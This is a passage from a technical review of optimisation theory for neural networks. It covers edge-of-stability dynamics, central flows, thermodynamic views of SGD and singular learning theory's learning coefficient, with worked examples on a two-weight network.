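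The correction works well for small steps. With $\eta k = 0.1$, gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.9 per step, gradient flow by 0.905 and the modified flow by 0.9003. With $\eta k = 2.1$ the true factor is $-1.1$, while gradient flow gives 0.12 and the modified flow 0.01, which is even further off. Adding more terms does not help. To match gradient descent exactly, the flow would have to shrink the weight at a rate per step of

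$$-\ln(1-\eta k) = \eta k + \tfrac12(\eta k)^2 + \tfrac13(\eta k)^3 + \dots,$$

and this series diverges once $\eta k$ reaches 1. A smooth flow along a line cannot jump to the other side of its resting point, whatever loss it descends. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found the same pattern in neural networks. The modified flow was slightly more accurate than gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed once oscillation set in, which is where most of the discrepancy arises.

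### Sharpness rises to the limit

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, using the full dataset at every step. They reported that the sharpness typically rose to $2/\eta$ and then stayed close to it, so oscillation is more than a minor issue.

The later paper shows a typical run of a vision transformer training on part of CIFAR-10. The learning rate is 0.01, so the limit is 200, and the sharpness reaches it at about step 2,900. The weights then begin to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, until the loss starts to rise. The sharpness suddenly falls below 200, the swings die down instead of diverging, and the sharpness climbs again. It hovers around 200 for the rest of training, and a second direction reaches the limit at about step 3,600. The loss often rises for short periods but falls in the long run. This regime is known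 as the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues class it as a simple empirical law, and they give Snell's law of refraction, which Fermat's principle explains, as an example of such a law in physics.

The initial climb is called progressive sharpening. It happens even in the two-weight network, where the sharpness rises from about 2 to 4 if training starts from tiny balanced weights and the target is $f(x) = 2x$. But for realistic networks, nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises or how fast. The theories below assume the rise and explain only what happens once the sharpness reaches the limit.

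### How oscillation reduces sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the sudden fall in 2023 by keeping one more term in the expansion of the loss than is usual. Suppose the weights are at a distance $x$ from a central point $\bar w$, along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient there is

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second pulls the weights back towards the centre, and if $S > 2/\eta$ they overshoot by more each time. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and is proportional to $x^2$, so it does not cancel as $x$ alternates in sign, and every step moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness. This push is negligible while the swings are small, but as they grow it eventually brings the sharpness below $2/\eta$, and the swings shrink. Damian and colleagues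 called this self-stabilisation.

The two-weight network shows this in a few steps. Its sharpness at zero loss is $a^2 + b^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the sharpness limit is 20. Suppose training starts at $(5, 0)$ with the target $ab = 2$. Gradient flow would keep $a^2 - b^2$ at 25 and end with a sharpness of 25.3, which is too high for gradient descent to settle there. Gradient descent converges only because its finite steps break this conservation law. Each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2e^2$, where $e$ is the error. As $e$ runs through 2, −3, 4.35, −4.92, 4.47, −1.43 and 0.32, $a^2 - b^2$ falls from 25 to 10.5. Training then settles at about $(3.30, 0.61)$, with a sharpness of 11.2.

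Here the sharpness falls once and stays low, because nothing pushes it up again at zero loss. In a larger network progressive sharpening does push it up, so the process repeats. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe the cycle for one sharp direction by

$$\dot x = yx, \qquad \dot y = \eta\left(r - \tfrac12\eta c\,x^2\right),$$

where $x$ is now the size of the swings, $y = \eta S - 2$ measures the excess sharpness, and time counts steps. The constant $r$ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and $c = \|\nabla S\|^2$. These equations resemble those for predators and prey, with the oscillation growing when sharpness is plentiful and then depleting it. As long as $r$ and $c$ stay constant, $x$ and $y$ return to their starting values after each cycle. Since $y$ is the rate of change of $\ln x$, its average over a cycle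 must be zero. The average of $\dot y$ must be zero too, so the average of $x^2$ is $2r/(\eta c)$.

### Central flow

Cohen and colleagues reach the same average without following the cycle. If the swings are fast compared with the rest of training, only the average of $x^2$, written $\sigma^2$, affects the long-term path. The centre of the oscillation then obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left(\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right).$$

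This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. To find the strength of the penalty, they use the observation that the sharpness stays near the limit and require it to stay there exactly. Only one value makes $dS/dt$ zero:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2} .$$

Since $r = -\eta\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L$, this equals $2r/(\eta c)$, which is the average over the cycle. Engineers similarly calculate the force a floor exerts on a box from the fact that the box does not fall through, without modelling the floor's atoms.

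The resulting path, called the central flow, is equivalent to gradient flow constrained to the region where $S \le 2/\eta$. At the boundary, the flow drops the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and moves along the boundary. When the curvature reaches $2/\eta$ in several directions, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces $\sigma^2$. Three conditions determine this matrix: no curvature may exceed $2/\eta$, only directions at that limit may oscillate, and no variance may be negative.

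The loss along the central flow never rises. Gradient descent has a higher loss, by about $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average for one sharp direction, because the weights are on the sides of the valley instead of at the bottom. The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger $\eta$ speeds up training but shrinks the region in which the weights can move.

Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp. At the edge of stability, its running average of squared gradients usually settles at a value that depends only on the current weights. They prove that the step sizes are then the solution of a minimisation problem. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix whose entries $p_i$ are the inverse step sizes, and $g_i$ are the slopes of the loss along the flow, RMSProp in effect minimises

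$$\sum_i\left(p_i + \frac{g_i^2}{\eta^2p_i}\right)$$

subject to stability, which requires $2P - H$ to have no negative eigenvalues. The first term favours large steps. The second slows training down, but it fades as $\eta$ grows. This is a minimum principle with a quantity specified in advance, though it gives the step sizes at one point and not the path. When Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the flow, it entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly.

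### How closely the flow tracks training

Cohen and colleagues tested central flows for gradient descent, RMSProp and a version of RMSProp with a single step size for all weights. They used six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and Mamba, a recent sequence model. The image networks learned part of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort sequences. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow moved steadily away from gradient descent. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve.

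Regis and Chewi compared central flow with rod flow on a perceptron with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each trained on 5,000 images. Rod flow, which they had introduced in *Rod Flow* (2026), has a separate equation for the oscillations. Both flows followed the centre of gradient descent's path more than ten times as closely as gradient flow did. Their error on the perceptron grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit and doubled when a third did, but remained less than a tenth of gradient flow's. Regis and Chewi also derived the first central flow for Adam. Adam averages successive gradients, so alternating ones mostly cancel. With Adam's usual settings, this raises the limit on the curvature (measured relative to the step sizes) from $2/\eta$ to $38/\eta$. Their flows for Adam were 20 to 30 times as accurate on the perceptron and vision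 transformer as the corresponding flow that leaves out oscillations, but only about six times as accurate on the convolutional network.

These networks are small because computing the flow takes much more computation than training. The flow is less accurate with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error, and it often breaks down with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. At very high rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, but the central flow never does.

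### Training on batches

All these tests used the full dataset at every step. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, extend the approach to random batches by tracking the mean and covariance of the weights over many runs. Their equations reduce to central flow when each step uses the full dataset. The limit is lower with random batches because the curvature varies from one batch to the next.

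An example with a single weight shows why. Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and that half the batches have a curvature of 12 and half a curvature of 24. A step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by $(1-1.2)^2 = 0.04$ or $(1-2.4)^2 = 1.96$, which average to exactly 1. The limit for the average curvature is therefore 18 rather than $2/\eta = 20$. But two steps with one batch of each kind multiply the squared distance by about 0.08, so it shrinks in a typical run. The average over runs stays constant only because a few runs draw unusually many batches with the higher curvature.

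Such extreme runs are also a problem for the theory, which assumes that the weights are roughly Gaussian. Schmid and Murray tested the theory on a linear network with 8 weights and on a small classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For the classifier, the predicted total variance was within 10 per cent of the measured value at low and moderate noise. The error grew with smaller batches, as the distribution of losses across runs developed heavier tails. These results are encouraging, but they fall far short of testing a central flow for large networks trained on batches.

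### Constraint or averaged mechanism?

Central flow looks like a global principle, because it replaces the oscillation with a constraint. Two recent results come closer to deriving the limit itself in a global way. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, introduced a function of two weight settings,

$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2 .$$

Its slope with respect to $w$ is zero exactly when a gradient step leads from $w$ to $w'$, and its slope with respect to $w'$ is zero exactly when a step leads back. The stationary points are therefore the resting points of gradient descent and the pairs of points between which it alternates. For the loss $\tfrac12kx^2$, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two settings and $\delta$ half the distance between them. Half of $A$ is then

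$$\tfrac12km^2 + \tfrac12\left(k - \tfrac2\eta\right)\delta^2 ,$$

and the second coefficient changes sign at the stability limit. Regis and Chewi derive central flow by descending on the midpoint while maximising over the oscillation. Below the limit the best oscillation is zero, and above it there is no maximum. At the limit every amplitude is equally good, so they have to add the requirement that the flow stays in the stable region. The variational principle thus gives the boundary, but not the strength of the penalty.

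The other result is an exact sum. If step $n$ moves the weights by $s_n$, and $h_n$ is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, then over a whole run

$$L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}} = \tfrac12\sum_n\|s_n\|^2\left(\tfrac2\eta - h_n\right).$$

Because the loss is bounded below, the average of $h_n$, weighted by $\|s_n\|^2$, must approach $2/\eta$ if the weights keep taking long steps. In the run from $(5, 0)$ this average is 19.75, although the run ends at a sharpness of 11.2. Litman uses a telescoping sum of this kind and extends it to batches, where the sum gains a term for the accumulated squared size of the noise. We can use the identity without solving the dynamics, but it constrains the curvature only when steps are long. It does not explain why the sharpness reaches the limit.

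On present evidence, central flow is best described as an averaged mechanism that can be written as a constraint. The penalty has the right strength because it equals the average effect of the oscillation. Regis and Chewi checked this in a run with two sharp directions. Averaged over 250 steps, the oscillations in rod flow nearly matched the matrix determined by central flow's constraint. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, calls the original derivation heuristic and identifies a regime in which central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent.

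The mechanism also shows where the constraint fails. In *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026), the size of the swings has its own equation and lags behind the sharpness. The model therefore reproduces the sharpness first overshooting $2/\eta$ and then settling, which central flow leaves out. When several directions are at the limit, the sharpness under gradient descent settles somewhat above $2/\eta$. In Marion's model it also settles above $2/\eta$, but by less.

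Even so, the constraint excludes every sharper end point for any smooth loss, regardless of the details of the data, as long as the approximation holds. We still have to follow the flow to find out which of the remaining end points training reaches.

### Does low sharpness explain generalisation?

Many researchers have hoped that the limit on sharpness would explain why trained networks do well on new data. The idea is that small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss at a flat minimum, so the solution should not depend on fine details of the training examples. If so, large learning rates would help by excluding sharp minima.

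However, sharpness depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. In the two-weight network, $(2, 1)$ has a sharpness of 5 and $(20, 0.1)$ a sharpness of 400, yet both compute $f(x) = 2x$. Dinh and colleagues made this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Low sharpness therefore cannot be necessary for generalisation. It might still correlate with good generalisation among the networks that training reaches, since training does not reach all rescaled versions equally.

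Tests of that weaker claim have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) and found that some sharpness-based measures were among the best predictors of performance on new data. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues used measures that account for rescaling and included larger models, such as transformers. They found little consistent correlation between sharpness and generalisation, and in several cases sharper networks did better on data unlike the training set. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate.

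The edge of stability suggests one reason for this. If a full-batch run ends at the edge, its sharpness is close to $2/\eta$ and mostly reflects the chosen learning rate. A correlation between sharpness and test error across such runs could then come from anything else the learning rate affects. Central flow does not resolve the question, because it treats the loss as a black box. It gives the strength of the sharpness penalty, but not its effect on the function the network learns.

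## Noisy training and free energy

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network on random batches. The batch gradient $g$ equals the full gradient $\nabla L$ only on average, and the difference between them is noise. Unless the network fits every example exactly, the noise persists at a minimum of the loss, and with a constant learning rate the weights keep moving. Training then has no end point for a principle to predict, but it may still have a stationary state, in which the weights keep moving while their statistics stay the same.

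### An exact balance

One step changes the squared length of the weight vector to

$$\|\theta - \eta g\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 - 2\eta\,\theta\cdot g + \eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

If the mean squared length is the same before and after the step, the last two terms must cancel on average:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot g] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 .$$

*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derived this relation and several similar ones. The name comes from physics, where such relations link the random jostling of a particle in a fluid to the friction that slows it down. Here the left side measures the pull of the gradient, and the right side measures the spreading caused by finite, noisy steps. The relation holds for non-Gaussian noise and for a loss of any shape. One special case is the balance between growth and weight decay in a batch-normalised unit, which sets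 how far each step turns the weights.

For example, suppose a single weight has loss $\tfrac12k\theta^2$, with $k = 5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and batch noise of variance 4. Each step halves the weight and adds noise of variance 0.04, so the weight's variance settles at $0.04/0.75 \approx 0.053$. Then $\mathbb{E}[\theta g]$ is 0.267 and $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ is 5.33, and both sides of the relation equal 0.533.

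Yaida trained a fully connected network on MNIST and, with momentum, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Over 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the running averages of the two sides of the equation converged in both networks. They also converged at lower learning rates, but took longer.

These tests establish less than they seem to. If we add up the first equation over $n$ steps without momentum, the averages of $\theta\cdot g$ and $\tfrac12\eta\|g\|^2$ differ by exactly

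$$\frac{\|\theta_0\|^2 - \|\theta_n\|^2}{2\eta n} .$$

The two sides therefore have to converge whenever the weights stay bounded, though they do so more slowly when $\eta$ is small. When they agree, the length of the weight vector is no longer changing much, but the weights may still be drifting. Yaida also warns that the relation is necessary for a stationary state but not sufficient. It is still a useful signal, since a scheduler that cut the learning rate by 10 per cent whenever the two sides agreed to within 1 per cent reached about the same accuracy as a schedule fixed in advance.

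Applying the same reasoning to the loss instead of the squared length gives a relation that is more informative about the loss surface. For small $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L\|^2 \approx \tfrac12\eta\,\mathbb{E}[g^\top H g],$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss were a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the left side would be proportional to $\eta$ at small learning rates. In the MNIST network it was, up to a rate of about 0.01. In the convolutional network it departed from a straight line even near 0.001, so theories that treat the loss as a bowl don't describe that network at ordinary learning rates.

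The stationary state is an assumption. With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the weights grow forever, as Soudry and colleagues showed, so Yaida added weight decay. At small learning rates there may also be many stationary states, one around each minimum, and early training determines which one the network reaches.

### The Gibbs distribution

Statistical physics has a much stronger principle for a particle in a fluid at temperature $T$. Its motion obeys

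$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW ,$$

where $dW$ stands for random kicks that are independent from moment to moment and equally strong in every direction. Wherever the particle starts, the probability of finding it at $\theta$ approaches the Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$. Among all distributions $q$, this is the one that minimises the free energy

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_q[L] - T\,H[q], \qquad H[q] = -\int q\ln q\,d\theta .$$

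The entropy $H[q]$ is large when $q$ is spread out, so minimizing the free energy balances low loss against a wide spread. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) uses the fact that the free energy falls at the rate $\mathbb{E}_q\|v\|^2$, where $v = -\nabla(L + T\ln q)$ is the average velocity of the particles at each point. It stops falling only when $v$ is zero everywhere, and $q$ is then the Gibbs distribution. If SGD behaved like this, it would obey a minimum principle in which the minimized quantity is known in advance and the outcome does not depend on the starting point.

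The closest match gives SGD a temperature of $\eta/2$ times the variance of the batch noise. For the single weight this is 0.2, so the Gibbs distribution has variance $T/k = 0.04$, compared with the true 0.053. The difference comes from the finite step size. Yaida objects to the whole comparison because SGD does not become the particle's equation in any limit. A unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps, each adding noise of variance proportional to $\eta^2$, so the total noise vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero and only gradient flow remains. Deriving the particle's equation requires setting $\eta$ to zero in the steps while keeping it positive in the noise, which may be a fair approximation when $\eta k$ is small.

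### Weights that circulate

The direction of the noise causes a bigger problem. Suppose two weights have the loss $\tfrac12(x^2 + 3y^2)$, the temperature is 1, and the kicks to $x$ and $y$ are equally strong but have a correlation of 0.8. The noise raises the average of $xy$ at the rate 1.6 and the gradient lowers it at four times its current value, so it settles at 0.4. The gradient moves the weights with velocity $(-x, -3y)$, which gives an average angular momentum of

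$$\mathbb{E}[x\dot y - y\dot x] = -2\,\mathbb{E}[xy] = -0.8 .$$

The kicks tend to push the weights out along the diagonal, and the gradient pulls $y$ back faster than $x$, so the weights return by a different route and circulate clockwise indefinitely. In the Gibbs distribution, $x$ and $y$ would be uncorrelated and the weights would not circulate.

A single weight can only move back and forth, so it cannot circulate. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017) finds the same contrast in a different learning rule, where one weight relaxes to equilibrium but several weights settle into a steady state that keeps producing entropy.

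Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) make the general argument in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*. In their continuous-time model, SGD minimises a free energy in which another potential, $\Phi$, replaces the loss. $\Phi$ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions. In the two-weight example, $\Phi$ is about $0.96x^2 - 2.31xy + 2.88y^2$, a valley tilted towards the diagonal. Its minimum is still at zero, but for more complicated losses the most probable weights may not be at a minimum of the loss. The part of the gradient that $\Phi$ does not account for drives the weights around closed loops.

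Chaudhari and Soatto define $\Phi$ as $-T$ times the logarithm of the stationary distribution. Any random process whose next step depends only on its current state has such a potential if it has a stationary distribution, and the corresponding free energy never rises. The triviality objection to variational principles therefore applies here too. Chaudhari and Soatto show how $\Phi$ depends on the gradient and the noise, but solving for $\Phi$ in a real network is about as hard as finding the stationary distribution directly.

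Their evidence about the noise is strong. In small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the noise covariance had a rank of only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the number of weights, so the noise was far from equal in all directions. The evidence for loops is weaker. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and found slow components in the movement of the weights, which pure Brownian motion would not produce. However, the peaks were not sharp and the full gradient fell by about a factor of three over the run, so a slow drift could have produced similar components.

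Whether training reaches equilibrium may also depend on model size. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization Beyond Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses unregularised linear regression. It places the change from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour at the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit every training example.

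Other researchers still use free energy but adjust the temperature. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the expected loss minus $T$ times the entropy of the weights, for some $T$ that rises with the learning rate. This is a weaker claim than saying the weights follow a Gibbs distribution, because the theory does not fix $T$ in advance. Researchers also don't agree on how to define temperature. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) lists three definitions: the learning rate divided by the batch size, the average kinetic energy of the weights in each layer, and the value that minimises the free energy.

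### Entropic forces

A more recent programme does without the stationary distribution. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the modified loss that corrects gradient flow for finite steps, and average it over batches:

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 .$$

The average of $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the noise, so the extra term pushes the weights towards places with less noise even where the full gradient is zero. They call this push an entropic force and the extra term an effective entropy. The name "entropy" can mislead, because training lowers this quantity, whereas minimising a free energy favours high entropy. The quantity is also a function of the weights at a single point and does not measure how widely they are spread.

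The two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ illustrates this force. Suppose the labels contain random errors, so that the batch gradient does not vanish even at the best fit. Each step still multiplies $a^2 - b^2$, which gradient flow would conserve, by $1 - \eta^2e^2$, where $e$ is now the slope of the batch loss with respect to $ab$, up to sign. If $e^2$ averages 0.01 and $\eta = 0.1$, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. If training first reaches $(2, 1)$, the noise then gradually moves the weights along the curve $ab = 2$ towards $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, where their gradients have equal size.

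Ziyin and colleagues generalise this to a balance between the layers of a deep ReLU network. If $g_i$ is the gradient for layer $i$, $W_i$ its weights and $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ the weight-decay term, every local minimum of the modified loss satisfies

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left(\|g_i\|^2 - \|g_j\|^2\right) = 4\gamma\left(\|W_i\|^2 - \|W_j\|^2\right).$$

Without weight decay, all layers have equal mean squared gradients. The paper compares this to the equipartition theorem, by which every direction of motion in a gas at equilibrium carries the same average energy. The balance appeared in a ReLU network trained on MNIST images labelled by another network. The result is easy to derive. Rescaling can change a network's weights without changing its function, and the balance rules out almost all of these equivalent weight settings.

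They also make larger claims, including that entropic forces explain progressive sharpening and why different networks form similar internal representations. In one of their examples, the gradients of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, which they say only the entropic term can explain. The limit on sharpness could also contribute, since a lower learning rate lets training enter sharper regions, where the same displacement produces a larger gradient.

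### Four measures of irreversibility

In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin and colleagues ask why this particular term should appear. They consider four ways to measure how far an update is from being reversible:

- the gap between one step and gradient flow over the same time
- the gap between one step and two steps of half the size
- the distance from the start after a step forward and a step with $\eta$ replaced by $-\eta$
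- the entropy production, which compares the probability of a step with that of its reverse.

The last of these measures needs artificial noise. With a finite dataset, SGD can reach only a finite number of points in one step, and usually no batch would return it to the previous point, so the ordinary entropy production is infinite. The remedy is to add a little Gaussian noise, multiply the resulting entropy production by the noise variance, and let the noise go to zero. To leading order in $\eta$, all four measures then give the same potential, $\tfrac{\eta}{4}\|U\|^2$, where $U$ is the update divided by $-\eta$.

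They checked this on a quadratic loss, where the agreement is easy to work out. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12k\theta^2$, a forward step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta k$ and the backward step multiplies the result by $1+\eta k$. The weight therefore ends up $\eta^2k^2\theta$ away from where it started. Dividing by $2\eta$ gives $\tfrac12\eta k^2\theta$, which is the slope of $\tfrac{\eta}{4}(k\theta)^2$. The values below are each measure divided by this leading-order value.

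| Measure | $\eta k = 0.1$ | $\eta k = 1$ | $\eta k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and gradient flow | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| One step and two half steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward and backward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy production | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last column, which is the edge of stability, the weight jumps from $\theta$ to $-\theta$ and back, so every step is as probable as its reverse and the entropy production is zero. The four measures agree when $\eta k$ is small, but $\eta k$ is often not small along a network's sharpest direction.

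Ziyin and colleagues infer from the equivalence a "Principle of Minimal Dissipation", by which training favours trajectories with a low rate of entropy production. In full-batch training, each step has a scaled entropy production of $2\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2$ and lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$. The total over a run is therefore about $2\eta$ times the drop in the loss, whichever path the weights take, so the principle can't mean that training minimises this total. The principle is more informative for training with batches, because the noise keeps producing entropy after the loss has stopped falling. The entropic force then moves the weights towards places where the noise produces less entropy, as it does in the two-weight network with noisy labels.

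### A larger learning rate and smaller updates

Surprisingly, the theory predicts that a larger learning rate can make the updates fluctuate less. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5 per cent of the target symbols replaced at random. After 1,000 steps they multiplied the learning rate by 5, left it unchanged or divided it by 5, and trained for another 1,000 steps. They measured the squared length of each update divided by the learning rate. This was smaller at the larger learning rate in the transformer, but larger in linear regression. Their explanation is that the transformer can move in many directions without raising the loss, so it can reach parameters where the updates fluctuate less, while the linear model has only one minimum.

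The measured quantity equals $\eta\|U\|^2$, so a fivefold increase in $\eta$ would raise it fivefold if $U$ stayed the same. For it to fall, $\|U\|^2$ must shrink more than fivefold, which is a large effect. But all the models used Adam, which makes the result harder to interpret. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradients, so the length of its update depends mainly on how well successive gradients agree. With the settings used here, $\|U\|^2$ is about 19 times smaller when successive gradients are independent noise than when they all agree. A transformer with a higher learning rate may have finished learning sooner, after which its gradients were mostly noise. Running every model until its loss stopped changing would help distinguish this explanation from an entropic force.

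The theorem also does not cover Adam in general. It requires the matrix of derivatives of $U$ to be symmetric, as it is when $U$ is the gradient of a loss. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient by a different amount, which usually breaks this symmetry. The correction for finite steps still exists, but it need not be the gradient of any potential, so there may be no function that training minimises. The experiment also used small models and three random seeds per schedule, so it does not yet establish the effect in large networks.

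Ziyin and colleagues themselves warn against calling the learning rate $\eta$ a temperature. In a physical system, heating the fluid need not change the force on the particle, but in SGD the learning rate multiplies both the gradient and the noise. If their transformer result holds up, raising $\eta$ can also make the system less noisy.

### Speed limits

Thermodynamics also limits how fast a system can change for a given entropy production. For gradient flow, the limit takes two lines to derive. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, so the integral of $\|\dot\theta\|^2$ over a run is the total drop $\Delta L$. For a given distance $d$ and time $t$ this integral is smallest when the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, which makes it $d^2/t$. Hence

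$$t \ge \frac{d^2}{\Delta L} .$$

In the two-weight network that starts at $(\sqrt3, 0)$ with the target $ab = 2$, the lower bound on the time needed to reduce the error to 1 per cent of its initial value is 0.53 units. Gradient flow takes 1.07 units.

*Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues, 2023) compared the bound with the training of small convolutional networks on up to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full dataset and very low learning rates. The networks wasted much of their entropy production at the start, when the loss fell quickly but accuracy hardly improved. From the point where test accuracy reached 12 per cent, the training time was roughly the same multiple of the bound for every dataset size. The training paths were not much longer than straight lines.

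This efficiency is relative to a fixed drop in the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes gradient flow ten times faster and divides the bound by ten, so the bound does not limit how quickly an engineer can train a network. Engineers cannot keep scaling up the loss indefinitely because large steps are unstable, a problem Seroussi and colleagues left for later work.

Okanohara extends the limit to noisy training, assuming Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions and has a constant temperature. The distance is then between the distributions of weights at the start and end of training, measured by the least mean squared movement that turns one into the other. Like the action principle, the limit depends on both ends of the path, so it can't predict where training goes. Okanohara also cautions that entropy production does not directly determine how well the trained model performs.

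## The volume of parameter space that a solution occupies

Unlike the earlier explanations, the volume hypothesis hardly depends on how training moves the weights. It holds that training finds simple functions because far more weight settings produce them, so even a blind search would usually find one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) tests a version in which the relative volumes of different neighbourhoods in parameter space, more than anything else except the loss, determine which kinds of network gradient descent produces.

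The two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ already has such a bias. If $a$ and $b$ are drawn uniformly at random between $-1$ and $1$, their product lies within 0.01 of zero in 5.6 per cent of draws, but within 0.01 of a half in only 0.7 per cent, because one small weight is enough to make the product small. In a model with a single weight drawn the same way, $f(x) = cx$, the weight would fall in each range 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying two weights therefore makes functions near $f(x) = 0$ about eight times as likely as functions near $f(x) = \tfrac12x$ before any training.

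### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, turns this kind of counting into a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not choose one setting of the weights $\theta$. It starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(\theta)$ over all of them, and after $n$ examples it assigns them the posterior distribution

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-nL(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta).$$

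Here $L$ is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave each example. Apart from the prior, this is the Gibbs distribution with temperature $1/n$. A region's total probability depends on how low its loss is and how much of the region has a loss that low.

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

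$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is the multiplicity, a whole number that is often 1. A minimum with a small $\lambda$ keeps a larger fraction of its volume as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For one weight with loss $\theta^2$, the permitted range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. With loss $\theta^4$, $\lambda = \tfrac14$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

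If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$. Classical statistics assumes this case, but in a neural network many weight settings give the same function. In the two-weight network, the loss is flat along the curve $ab = s$, so $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. When $s = 0$, the curve becomes two lines that cross at the origin. The theory is named after singularities such as this crossing. There $\lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$ but $m$ is 2, and the extra logarithm accounts for the large volume of the zero function.

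Unlike sharpness, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the same at $(2, 1)$ and $(20, 0.1)$, because rescaling the weights changes $c$ but not $\lambda$. However, $\lambda$ describes only a single neighbourhood, while the volume hypothesis concerns the total volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that individual minima may be small, as long as many of them perform similarly on new data.

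### When a more complex solution takes over

Watanabe's formula for the free energy follows roughly from $V(\varepsilon)$. With $n$ examples, the factor $e^{-nL}$ suppresses weights whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum. The probability of a neighbourhood is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}\,V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$ if $m = 1$. The free energy $F$ is minus the logarithm of this probability, before normalisation:

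$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n .$$

The exact expansion, which holds under certain technical conditions, also contains $-(m-1)\ln\ln n$ and terms that stay bounded, one of which depends on the prior.

Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.02 lower than solution A but a learning coefficient 5 higher. B becomes more probable when

$$0.02\,n > 5\ln n ,$$

which happens at about 1,900 examples. With 1,000 examples, A is still about two million times as probable as B. With 3,000, B is more than a hundred million times as probable as A. Near the crossover, about 130 further examples multiply the odds by ten, so the change is fairly sudden even though nothing in the formula jumps. Each unit of difference in the bounded terms moves the crossover by about 60 examples.

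### Pentagons and hexagons

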